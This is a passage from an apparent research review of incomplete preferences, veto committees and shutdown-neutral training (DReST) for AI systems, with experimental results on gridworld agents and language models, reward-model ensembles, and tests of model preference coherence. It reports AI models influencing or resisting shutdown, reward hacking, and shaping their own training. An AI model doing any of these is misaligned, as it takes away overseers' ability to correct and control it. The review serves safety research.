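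A promise of 10 percent of all future computers would not become trivial to keep in this way. Promises can also lose their meaning as an agent learns. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get to heaven, but who later concludes that neither souls nor heaven exist. Keeping the old goal literally would mean acting on increasingly strained hypotheticals. Adapting it, for instance to avoiding torture in this life, leaves room to dispute what was promised. Developers may also change an AI by further training, whether or not its subagents consent. Ngo expects that AIs will eventually be able to influence their own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading people to train them differently.

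Outside oversight could also change the balance between subagents. Ngo suggests that a subagent that shares human values could gain influence because it could easily warn people about the others, even if it never did. Suppose two subagents use Nash bargaining to divide 100 units of resources, each values resources in proportion to the amount it gets, and each would have 20 units without an agreement. They split the resources evenly. Now suppose the subagent that shares human values would warn the developers if talks failed, and the developers would leave it with 40 units and the other with none. It then gets 70 units in the bargain and the other gets 30. The threat works only if people would believe the warning and act on it, and the other subagent cannot block the message.

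### Making vetoes last

Vetoes should last longer when the members gain little by giving them up. David and John's randomized contract gives each of them less than 0.05 units of utility over three offers, so they would not sign it if drawing it up took 0.05 units from each. But if they ordered pizza a thousand times, the same contract would give each of them about 47 units. A one-off obstacle to such deals is therefore a weak safeguard for an AI that runs for years. Designers would need to prevent the members from making binding deals, or give at least one member values that no available offer could satisfy, such as the large penalty for losing human control.

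Designers would also have to prevent members from losing influence through learning. Members with the same beliefs would keep their weights, but a committee whose members know different things might catch more problems. If beliefs differ, designers could keep the weights fixed and accept some inefficiency. In the cake example, a robot with fixed equal weights would split the cake, and Alice and Bob would each give up 7 units of expected utility by their own estimates.

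Training may be harder to guard against, because it can have the same effect as a contract without any member agreeing to it. If developers reward an AI according to which pizza it ends up with, settings that produce pepperoni instead of mushroom will score higher, and training will favour them even if they weaken a veto. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* suggests that a single-number reward probably cannot teach an agent to have a gap in its revealed preferences. Developers could keep the veto rule outside the part of the system they train, or penalize the agent for paying to cross the gap. Either way, they would have to accept somewhat worse results, such as three of every 64 pizzas being mushroom when they could have been pepperoni.

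## Experiments that train agents to lack certain preferences

Developers could also design a reward that keeps an agent's preferences incomplete. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested such a reward in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They wanted agents that work well but have no preference about how long they run before shutting down. This work and its successors are the most direct experimental tests of incomplete preferences as a safety measure.

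### Why a tie is too fragile

The idea grew out of the theorems in *The shutdown problem* about agents that try to cause or prevent their own shutdown. One theorem shows that more patient agents, which will give up more now for later gains, will also give up more now to control the shutdown button later.

An agent with no preference about the shutdown button would have no reason to tamper with it, but Thornley also proves that an agent with complete and transitive preferences can only rarely lack a preference between a short run and a long one. Suppose an agent searches for facts, and can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer finding more facts to finding fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3 facts, it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 3,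 which gives it a reason to avoid an early shutdown. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of short and long runs.

The argument that preferences lead an agent to tamper with the button assumes that the agent does not mind tampering in itself. Thornley doubts that developers could train an aversion to tampering that is strong and general enough to rely on. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about people's wishes would mind ignoring a request to stop, just as a dog may want to eat something but drop it when told to.

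Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so finding more facts in a long run never makes it prefer that run to a short one. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. The trained agent should therefore pick a run length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

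Thornley and colleagues argue that this would not produce an AI that resists shutdown half the time, because an AI in the real world rarely chooses a run length outright. Its actions usually only change the odds of shutting down at different times, and an agent willing to choose at random between two run lengths has no reason to give anything up to change those odds.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is. It still refuses to spend resources to block the button, and it can decide about investments, which Thornley's simpler rule left open. If both lengths are weighted equally, spending 1 unit now to get 10 in the second period gives −1 if the run is short and 9 if it is long, a total of 8, so the agent invests. It acts as if it could not affect when it shuts down, much like the subagents in Wentworth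 and Lorell's veto committee, but it does not need false beliefs to do so.

### A reward for varying the run length

The training method is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same game many times in a row, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same run length. In run number *i* of the series, a coin worth *c* earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m}$$

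Here *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The designers set λ to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. If it chooses the long run again, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.59. If it switches to the short run, the multiplier is 0.9<sup>−5</sup>, or 1.69. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot deliberately alternate. Over 32 runs, an agent that collected every coin it could would earn about 15.9 in total if it always chose the same length, and about 32.7 on average if it chose between the two lengths at random with equal probability. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes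 expected reward chooses every length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

Two scores measure how close an agent comes to this. If *p*<sub>l</sub> is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*, *C*<sub>l</sub> is the average value of the coins it collects in runs of that length, and *m*<sub>l</sub> is the most it could collect in them, then

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l \qquad\qquad \text{Usefulness}=\sum_l p_l\,\frac{C_l}{m_l}$$

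Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, illustrate the scores with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that gives it a third. The best it can do is collect a coin worth 2 in the short run or a coin worth 4 in the long run. Ignoring a small discount for later coins, four possible agents would score as follows:

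| What the agent does | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the button and takes the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Presses nine times in ten and takes the best coin either way | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Presses half the time and takes the best coin either way | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Presses half the time but always takes the 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

### From one grid to unseen grids

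Thornley and colleagues began with very simple agents, which stored a separate set of probabilities for each situation they could meet. In the main gridworld, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Ten agents were trained with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 runs. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

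DReST divides each coin's value by the maximum the agent could have collected, which developers often won't know for real tasks. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out that step in another gridworld, where one run length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin whose value they varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that value was between 0.1 and 10, which means the agents still chose their less common run length at least 11 percent of the time. A rough estimate of the maximum may be enough.

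These agents faced the same grids in testing as in training, so they could have memorized what to do. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. The test grids were not rotations or reflections of any grid in the training set. The researchers used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| | Neutrality on new grids | Usefulness on new grids |
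|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, but their Usefulness fell more on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The DReST agents' higher Usefulness does not mean they collected more coins in total, because each run is scored only against others of the same length.

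### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of gridworlds and tested whether it would influence a human overseer in order to run for longer. A version trained with an ordinary reward did so on 91 percent of 100 prompts, and the DReST version did so on 47 percent. But an agent that chose at random would do so about half the time, so the DReST version may have learned only to randomize.

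The revised paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a better test with two larger models. The researchers trained them on 2,048 prompts that offered a good and a bad option for each of two run lengths. They then tested the models on new kinds of tasks, and on 500 prompts that let them influence when shutdown happened. In these 500 prompts, as in the example of blocking the button, influencing shutdown raised the expected score overall but lowered the score for every possible run length.

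| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality on new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Both models ended well below one half, so randomness alone cannot explain these results. The training offered only definite run lengths, so the models carried something over to choices about odds, as Thornley's theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that an agent will never give up anything to influence shutdown, and a probability of 0.30 is well above zero. An AI that took each such chance with probability 0.30 would take at least one of ten independent chances 97 percent of the time.

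Further prompts tested whether the models had learned the intended rule. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score for each run length, was close to indifferent when the scores stayed the same, and weakly avoided it when they fell. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for each length. It may have learned a cruder rule, to avoid influencing shutdown, which seems safe but could make it less useful.

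### The coins that Usefulness leaves out

Thorstad objects that the Usefulness score does not reflect a large loss of performance. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button and one that presses it half the time both get the maximum score of 1, but the second collects a quarter less value on average. Thorstad compares the second agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you have not paid, so you should not pay. This argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that pressing the button would give it time to collect more.

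The loss grows with the value of a longer run. If the second coin were worth 1,000 instead of 4, the neutral agent would collect 501 on average and give up 499. With two equally likely lengths, it can never lose more than half of what it could have collected, but with ten it could lose up to 90 percent. DReST agents learned about as quickly as ordinary ones, but that does not address this objection, which is about the value of the work they do once trained.

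Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that average coins collected would be closer to what people mean by usefulness. They chose their score because an agent could do well on average coins only by preferring longer runs, which they are trying to prevent. Thornley responds that an AI in the real world would plan as if its chances of shutdown were fixed, rather than choosing at random between finishing a job and stopping early. It could therefore still invest and work towards distant goals. Thornley also defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot could still try to avoid being hit by a car.

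This answers the objection about random choices but leaves another drawback. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 percent to 99 percent, and the agent earns another $100 if it keeps running. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people could shut this agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. Cullen and colleagues have yet to measure how much such agents achieve overall. Thorstad argues that whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how likely AIs are to resist shutdown in the first place.

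### What a gridworld agent cannot do

An agent in a gridworld cannot rewrite itself, build a successor or deceive the people watching it. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a capable AI that could do these things would keep the gap in its preferences. The gridworld agent cannot, for example, complete its preferences through the kind of contract that Wentworth and Lorell describe.

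DReST also depends on the agent forgetting its earlier runs. Designers can guarantee this in a gridworld, but a more capable agent might leave itself notes and use them to alternate between short and long runs. It would then earn about 32.9 over 32 runs, slightly more than the 32.7 it could expect from choosing by coin toss. Training would then reward a fixed schedule, which would not show that the agent lacked a preference.

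Thornley expects this gap to be easier to train than full alignment with human values, because developers can observe run lengths accurately and the rule is simple. Nobody has yet compared how well the two persist in unfamiliar situations.

In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley concedes that the gap does not by itself stop an AI from creating other agents that resist shutdown. If creating them looked worthwhile for every possible run length, the AI would do it. Thornley offers two reasons for hope. The easiest way to make a new agent is to copy oneself, and exact copies would have the same gap. The AI would also not give anything up to hide what it was doing in order to delay shutdown, so people would probably notice. The first reason is weaker for an AI whose job is to train other AIs, because it would already have the means to make agents unlike itself.

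## Experiments that combine several reward models or groups of people

Outside the work on DReST, machine-learning researchers have tested training rules that combine scores from reward models in ways that resemble vetoes, products and bargains. Most of this work does not cite subagent theories or geometric rationality. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much people would like them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce answers with high scores.

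### Letting one reward model sink an answer

Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and to be cautious wherever their scores differ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ways of doing this from a single formula. For *k* reward models that count equally, it is

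$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the score from reward model *i*, and a smaller β means more caution. When β is very large, the formula gives the ordinary average. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score, so one low score is enough to make the combined score low. Suppose two reward models score an answer at 1 and 3. With a β of 1, the combined score is about 1.57, between the lowest score of 1 and the average of 2. An answer that both models score at 1.6 would rank higher, despite its lower average.

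The main experiments on these rules date from 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training data in place of people. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

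In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one with the best combined score. As scored by the large model, ensembles did up to about 30 percent better than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent better when they were noisy. With noisy labels, picking by the average score eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but picking by the lowest score did not. Training the language model on the lowest score stopped reward hacking completely only with a small added penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

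The five reward models in that experiment all started from the same pretrained network. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch to get more varied ensembles. They had reward models choose among summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The larger model rated the chosen summary better 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 percent for an ensemble with separate pretraining. These ensembles used the average of their members' scores. Using the lowest score instead generally gave worse results, although it did slightly better on this task when the reward models were small.

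Even the varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking. When the researchers trained the language model for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8 percent in the human-labelled data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them short and vague. All the reward models gave these habits high scores, so taking the lowest score did not penalize them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the data the reward models learned from, and that the reward models all make the same mistake on such answers.

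An ensemble therefore helps against chance errors in one reward model, but not against errors from the shared data. Later work has not removed this limit. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to a method that trains directly on people's comparisons. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cautions that different seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors once training starts to exploit them.

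### Multiplying instead of adding

Developers often want an answer to be good in several respects, such as being both helpful and harmless. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, count an answer as good in one respect if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. In the standard model of such choices, the probability of this is σ(*r* − *r*<sup>ref</sup>), where *r* and *r*<sup>ref</sup> are the two answers' scores and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). If the judgments in different respects are independent, then

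$$P(\text{good in every respect})=\prod_i \sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

$$\ln P(\text{good in every respect})=\sum_i \ln\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

Adding these log-sigmoid scores therefore ranks answers by the product of their probabilities of being good. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of being good in each of two respects, and another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. The ordinary scores, measured from the reference answers, add up to 4.39 in both cases, so a plain sum ranks the answers equally. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the log-sigmoid sum ranks the balanced answer higher.

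Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. Training on the sum of log-sigmoid scores produced more answers that improved on the original model in both respects than training on the best weighted sum they found. The advantage was largest after heavy training, when models trained on the plain sum had begun to exploit errors in the rewards. One reason is that log-sigmoid scores rise little when an already good answer improves. With a standard setting, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the trained model about ten times as likely to give it under plain scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under log-sigmoid scores.

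Because a probability can't exceed 1, this product also avoids a weakness of multiplying speed by accuracy. An answer with a 10 percent chance of being harmless can't score above 0.1, however helpful it is. But the reference answer matters as much as the zero point does in bargaining. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used a score that about 15 percent of the original model's answers would beat. When they instead used the same reference score for every prompt, the results were worse than with no transformation.

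Newer comparisons of sums and products have mixed results. In a controlled test on mathematics problems in *Self-Harmony* (2025), the product led to slightly faster early learning but similar final performance. *C-MORAL* (2026) recommends a geometric mean for designing drug molecules, because a sum tends to push one property to an extreme and sacrifice another. *GTAlign* (2025) trains on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the language model's welfare. A rise in that number would not show that the product is the better rule, because the formula defines the welfare being measured.

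*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a failure that can happen even when every reward is sound. Suppose developers reward a model both for code that passes its tests and for code that runs fast. Across several models, tasks and ways of combining rewards, the trained models learned to get the secondary reward (speed, in this example) almost every time, while their correctness collapsed. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this happens with any rule that treats the rewards alike and gives some reward for success on just one of them. The theorem does not cover a strict product of the rewards, which gives nothing for fast code that fails its tests. However, if a model rarely writes correct code at the start, a strict product gives it almost no reward to learn from.

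Researchers can also use Nash bargaining at each training step to combine the changes to the network that would improve each objective. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that weights each objective so that its weight multiplied by its improvement is approximately 1. This is the condition for maximizing the product of the improvements, with no change to the network as the disagreement point. Suppose the changes for two objectives are at right angles, and one is ten times as large because its objective is measured in smaller units. Adding the changes moves the network ten times as far in that objective's direction, whereas bargaining moves it equally far in both. But each bargain starts from where the last one ended, so the finished model may differ from the one that a single bargain at the start would have produced.

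### Training for several groups of people

Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices in one reward model, which mostly reflects the largest group. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) instead separated the groups' preferences when learning rewards. In a controlled setting with no noise in the data, overall accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

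Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model must fall short for a minority, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the minority becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Their method sorts users into groups by which of several reward models best predicts each person's choices. It then repeatedly trains the language model on the reward of whichever group the model currently serves worst.

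In one experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences. The win rates below show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model, when judging by each group's preferences:

| Training | Reward model's accuracy, first group | Reward model's accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 67% | 70% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
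| One reward model, first group twice as large | 73% | 49% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 72% | 42% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The second group gained a lot from the worst-off rule, and the first group lost little or nothing. But the test used only 50 prompts, and simulated people may disagree more neatly than real ones. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tries to help very small minorities by also learning from preferences the groups share, such as liking short answers.

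When interests conflict more sharply, the worst-off rule can impose a large loss on one group for a small gain to another. If one policy gives two groups 10 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 1.1, the rule picks the second, so the first group loses 8 and the other gains 0.1. Nash bargaining with zero as the disagreement point picks the first policy because the product of the two groups' payoffs is 10, compared with 2.2 for the second.

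*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses training that maximises the product of different groups' rewards (the Nash product), their average, or the reward of the worst-off group. In its example, half the people value answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair of answers, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise. If developers learn the two groups' rewards separately, the products are 0, ¼ and 0, so the Nash product selects B.

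Comparisons show only differences between scores, so no number of them can determine where each group's zero lies, and the researchers have to choose it. They add the same constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and note that a different constant can lead to a different policy. Suppose the compromise, B, is worth only 0.4 to each group. Adding 0.5 to every reward gives B a product of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for A or C, so B wins. Adding 1 instead gives B 1.96 and the others 2, so B loses.

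Zhong and colleagues also prove limits on how much harm a shortage of data can do. They score each policy using the least favourable rewards that still fit the comparisons, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent evaluates plans using the worst plausible world. The guarantees assume that developers know which group each comparison came from and that people answer honestly.

### What comparisons leave out

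Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to test how well training serves each group. They measured distortion, which here is the average utility a group could get from its best fixed mix of options, divided by what the trained system gives it. Their method learned from one simulated comparison per person and could serve different coffees to different groups. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, meaning that its best fixed mix would have given it 8 percent more utility. Under a method that gives everyone the same mix, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.28.

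Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, had shown that some distortion is unavoidable when everyone must get the same mix. They give each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that someone prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where a higher β means more reliable choices. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

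$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For a β of 5, this is about 2.5. Comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. Suppose a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A then wins almost half of its comparisons, like every other answer. But its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others, so a method that relies on these comparisons may select an answer with only 40 percent of A's average utility.

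Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Such a mix is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two mixes, which is unrelated to Nash bargaining. For standard RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove only that distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 when β is 5. That bound no longer holds if developers restrict how far the model can drift from its starting point, as they usually do. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. This happens because the reward model is also fitted to comparisons with an answer that the restricted model can hardly ever give, which can make it misrank two answers that the restricted model can give.

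Distortion treats the highest average utility as the goal, in line with Harsanyi's theorem, but other rules have different goals. In the example with answer A, always giving A maximizes the average but leaves four users in five with zero utility. If zero utility is everyone's disagreement point, Nash bargaining gives A a fifth of the time, which matches its supporters' share of users. Maximizing the worst-off user's utility gives A one time in eleven. The Nash result is the same whether the majority values the other answers at 0.1 or 0.9, so developers using it would need to know the size of each group but not how strongly its members feel.

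A proportional split like this can also arise without anyone choosing a bargaining rule. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs after people with different tastes select which outputs to keep. When the tastes are far enough apart, the process approaches a weighted Nash bargain, in which each taste's share of the outputs equals its weight in the selection. In simulations, the shares matched the weights very closely when tastes were far apart and less closely when they overlapped.

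### From the training rule to the trained model

These experiments show that the choice of rule affects what a language model learns, even when the data and reward models stay the same. The worst-case rule, which judges each answer by its lowest score, resembles a veto but can rank answers that a veto would leave unranked. Suppose two reward models score one answer at 3 and 1, and another at 1.5 and 2. If two committee members valued the answers this way and each had a veto, the committee would refuse to swap either answer for the other. The worst-case rule compares 1 with 1.5 and picks the second answer. It gives every answer a single number, so it can compare any two answers, and training maximizes an ordinary average of those numbers.

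Developers can also discard the reward models once training ends. After that, the ensemble can block the language model's plans only if it continues to screen answers while the system runs, as in consensus sampling. The voting rule at that stage can matter a great deal. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports a bargaining game among three language-model representatives in which majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense, while unanimity passed only two, both of which helped everyone.

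The training experiments graded answers to prompts, so they don't show what goals the trained models would pursue as agents. A model trained on a product of helpfulness and harmlessness might still accept a gamble that could ruin its users, and a model trained to serve the worst-off group might still resist shutdown to keep serving it. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same reward models, combining the rewards with a sum for one copy and a minimum or a product for the others, and then giving each copy the same opportunities to acquire resources or delay a shutdown.

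## Measurements of how far current models act as single maximizers

Researchers have also run simpler tests on models trained in the usual way. In some, they ask models to choose between outcomes and check whether the choices fit a utility function. In others, they give models tasks that would be easier to finish by taking a forbidden shortcut or refusing to stop. If models come to act on one consistent utility function as they grow more capable, anyone who builds an AI as a committee is working against that trend. Otherwise, the coherence argument for expecting dangerous maximizers loses support.

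### Consistent answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models about 500 possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question named two events, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the events in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

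They then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers. Their statistical model gives each event an average utility *m* and a variance *v*. To predict a choice between two events, it divides the gap between their averages by the square root of their combined variance:

$$z=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}$$

The probability that the language model chooses the first event should equal the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and the property rights have an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time.

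Larger models fitted this description better. The largest models had cyclic preferences in less than 1 percent of sets of three events, compared with 25 percent for an agent that settled every pair by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the weighted average of its possible results, as an expected utility maximizer would. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

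The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own values had changed a lot, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that current models resist such changes.

The questionnaire cannot detect incomplete preferences, because it requires an answer of A or B even from a model that cannot rank the wedding album against the Fabergé egg. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. But a model that chooses each option half the time could be indifferent or could be unable to rank them. To find out which, researchers would have to add a dollar to the egg and see whether the model then chose it reliably, as an indifferent model would.

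Another objection is that the models' choices had no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models start on whichever task they picked. More capable models again had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. Models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The trend towards consistent choices therefore extends beyond hypothetical questions, but each trial tested only one choice between two tasks.

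A goal should also affect how an agent acts after it has chosen. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won.

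| What the researchers changed | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, compared with no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges, who did not see the promises, could tell the difference. The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay, although a harmful sponsor did affect their work. In any case, a utility function that predicts questionnaire answers this well can still fail to predict how hard a model works for outcomes that the function ranks highly. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence that a model pursues a goal over time.

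### Trade-offs and multiple rankings

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models weigh one consideration against another. Each model played a game in which it could choose 1, 2 or 3 points and was told that its goal was to get as many as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 points also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 points earned the model free time. A model that weighed points against penalties would choose 3 points when the penalty was mild and fewer when it was severe.

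Eight models each played the six versions, which makes 48 pairs of model and version. Five pairs (10.4 percent), from four of the models, showed a clear and orderly trade-off. Seventeen pairs showed a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2 percent) showed none.

The low share is weaker evidence against a single utility function than it seems. A model that always takes the 3 points counts as showing no trade-off, but an agent that cared only about points would do the same, and the prompt had made points the goal. Erratic responses are stronger evidence against a single maximizer. Nearly half the pairs had irregular patterns as severity rose, though in some of them the model's choices hardly changed.

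Numerical judgments provide another check. If a model thinks somebody would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also think $50 would compensate them for swapping the first for the second. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports large and persistent violations of such rules across six models asked about flights, apartments and hotels. But the models were estimating another person's preferences, so the errors are weak evidence about any goals the models have.

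The result closest to subagent theory comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young's *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They had seven fairly small open models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has a single ranking with some random noise, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. In nearly every combination of model and topic, violations of this rule were too large to be noise. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

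Such patterns can arise when a model switches between several consistent rankings. The three company directors described earlier ranked their plans Z, X, Y; X, Y, Z; and Y, Z, X. A model that picked one of these rankings at random for each choice would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

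This is consistent with the finding that cycles are rare in large models. If the model in the example picked A over C only 60 percent of the time, it would break the rule without producing a cycle. The seven models were also much smaller than the largest ones in *Utility Engineering*.

A ranking in such a mixture is not necessarily a subagent's goal. Describing several models' answers about city populations also took more than one ranking, even though those questions have a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion than a conflict of values. Chawla and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the models.

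The mixture also behaves differently from a veto committee. These questionnaires give the model no default option to keep, so a veto could never show up in the answers. Researchers could give a model one option and offer to swap it for the other, then repeat the test with the options reversed. But even a model that refused both swaps might just favour whatever it already had. No test of choices alone can establish that a model contains subagents.

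### Consistent and inconsistent errors

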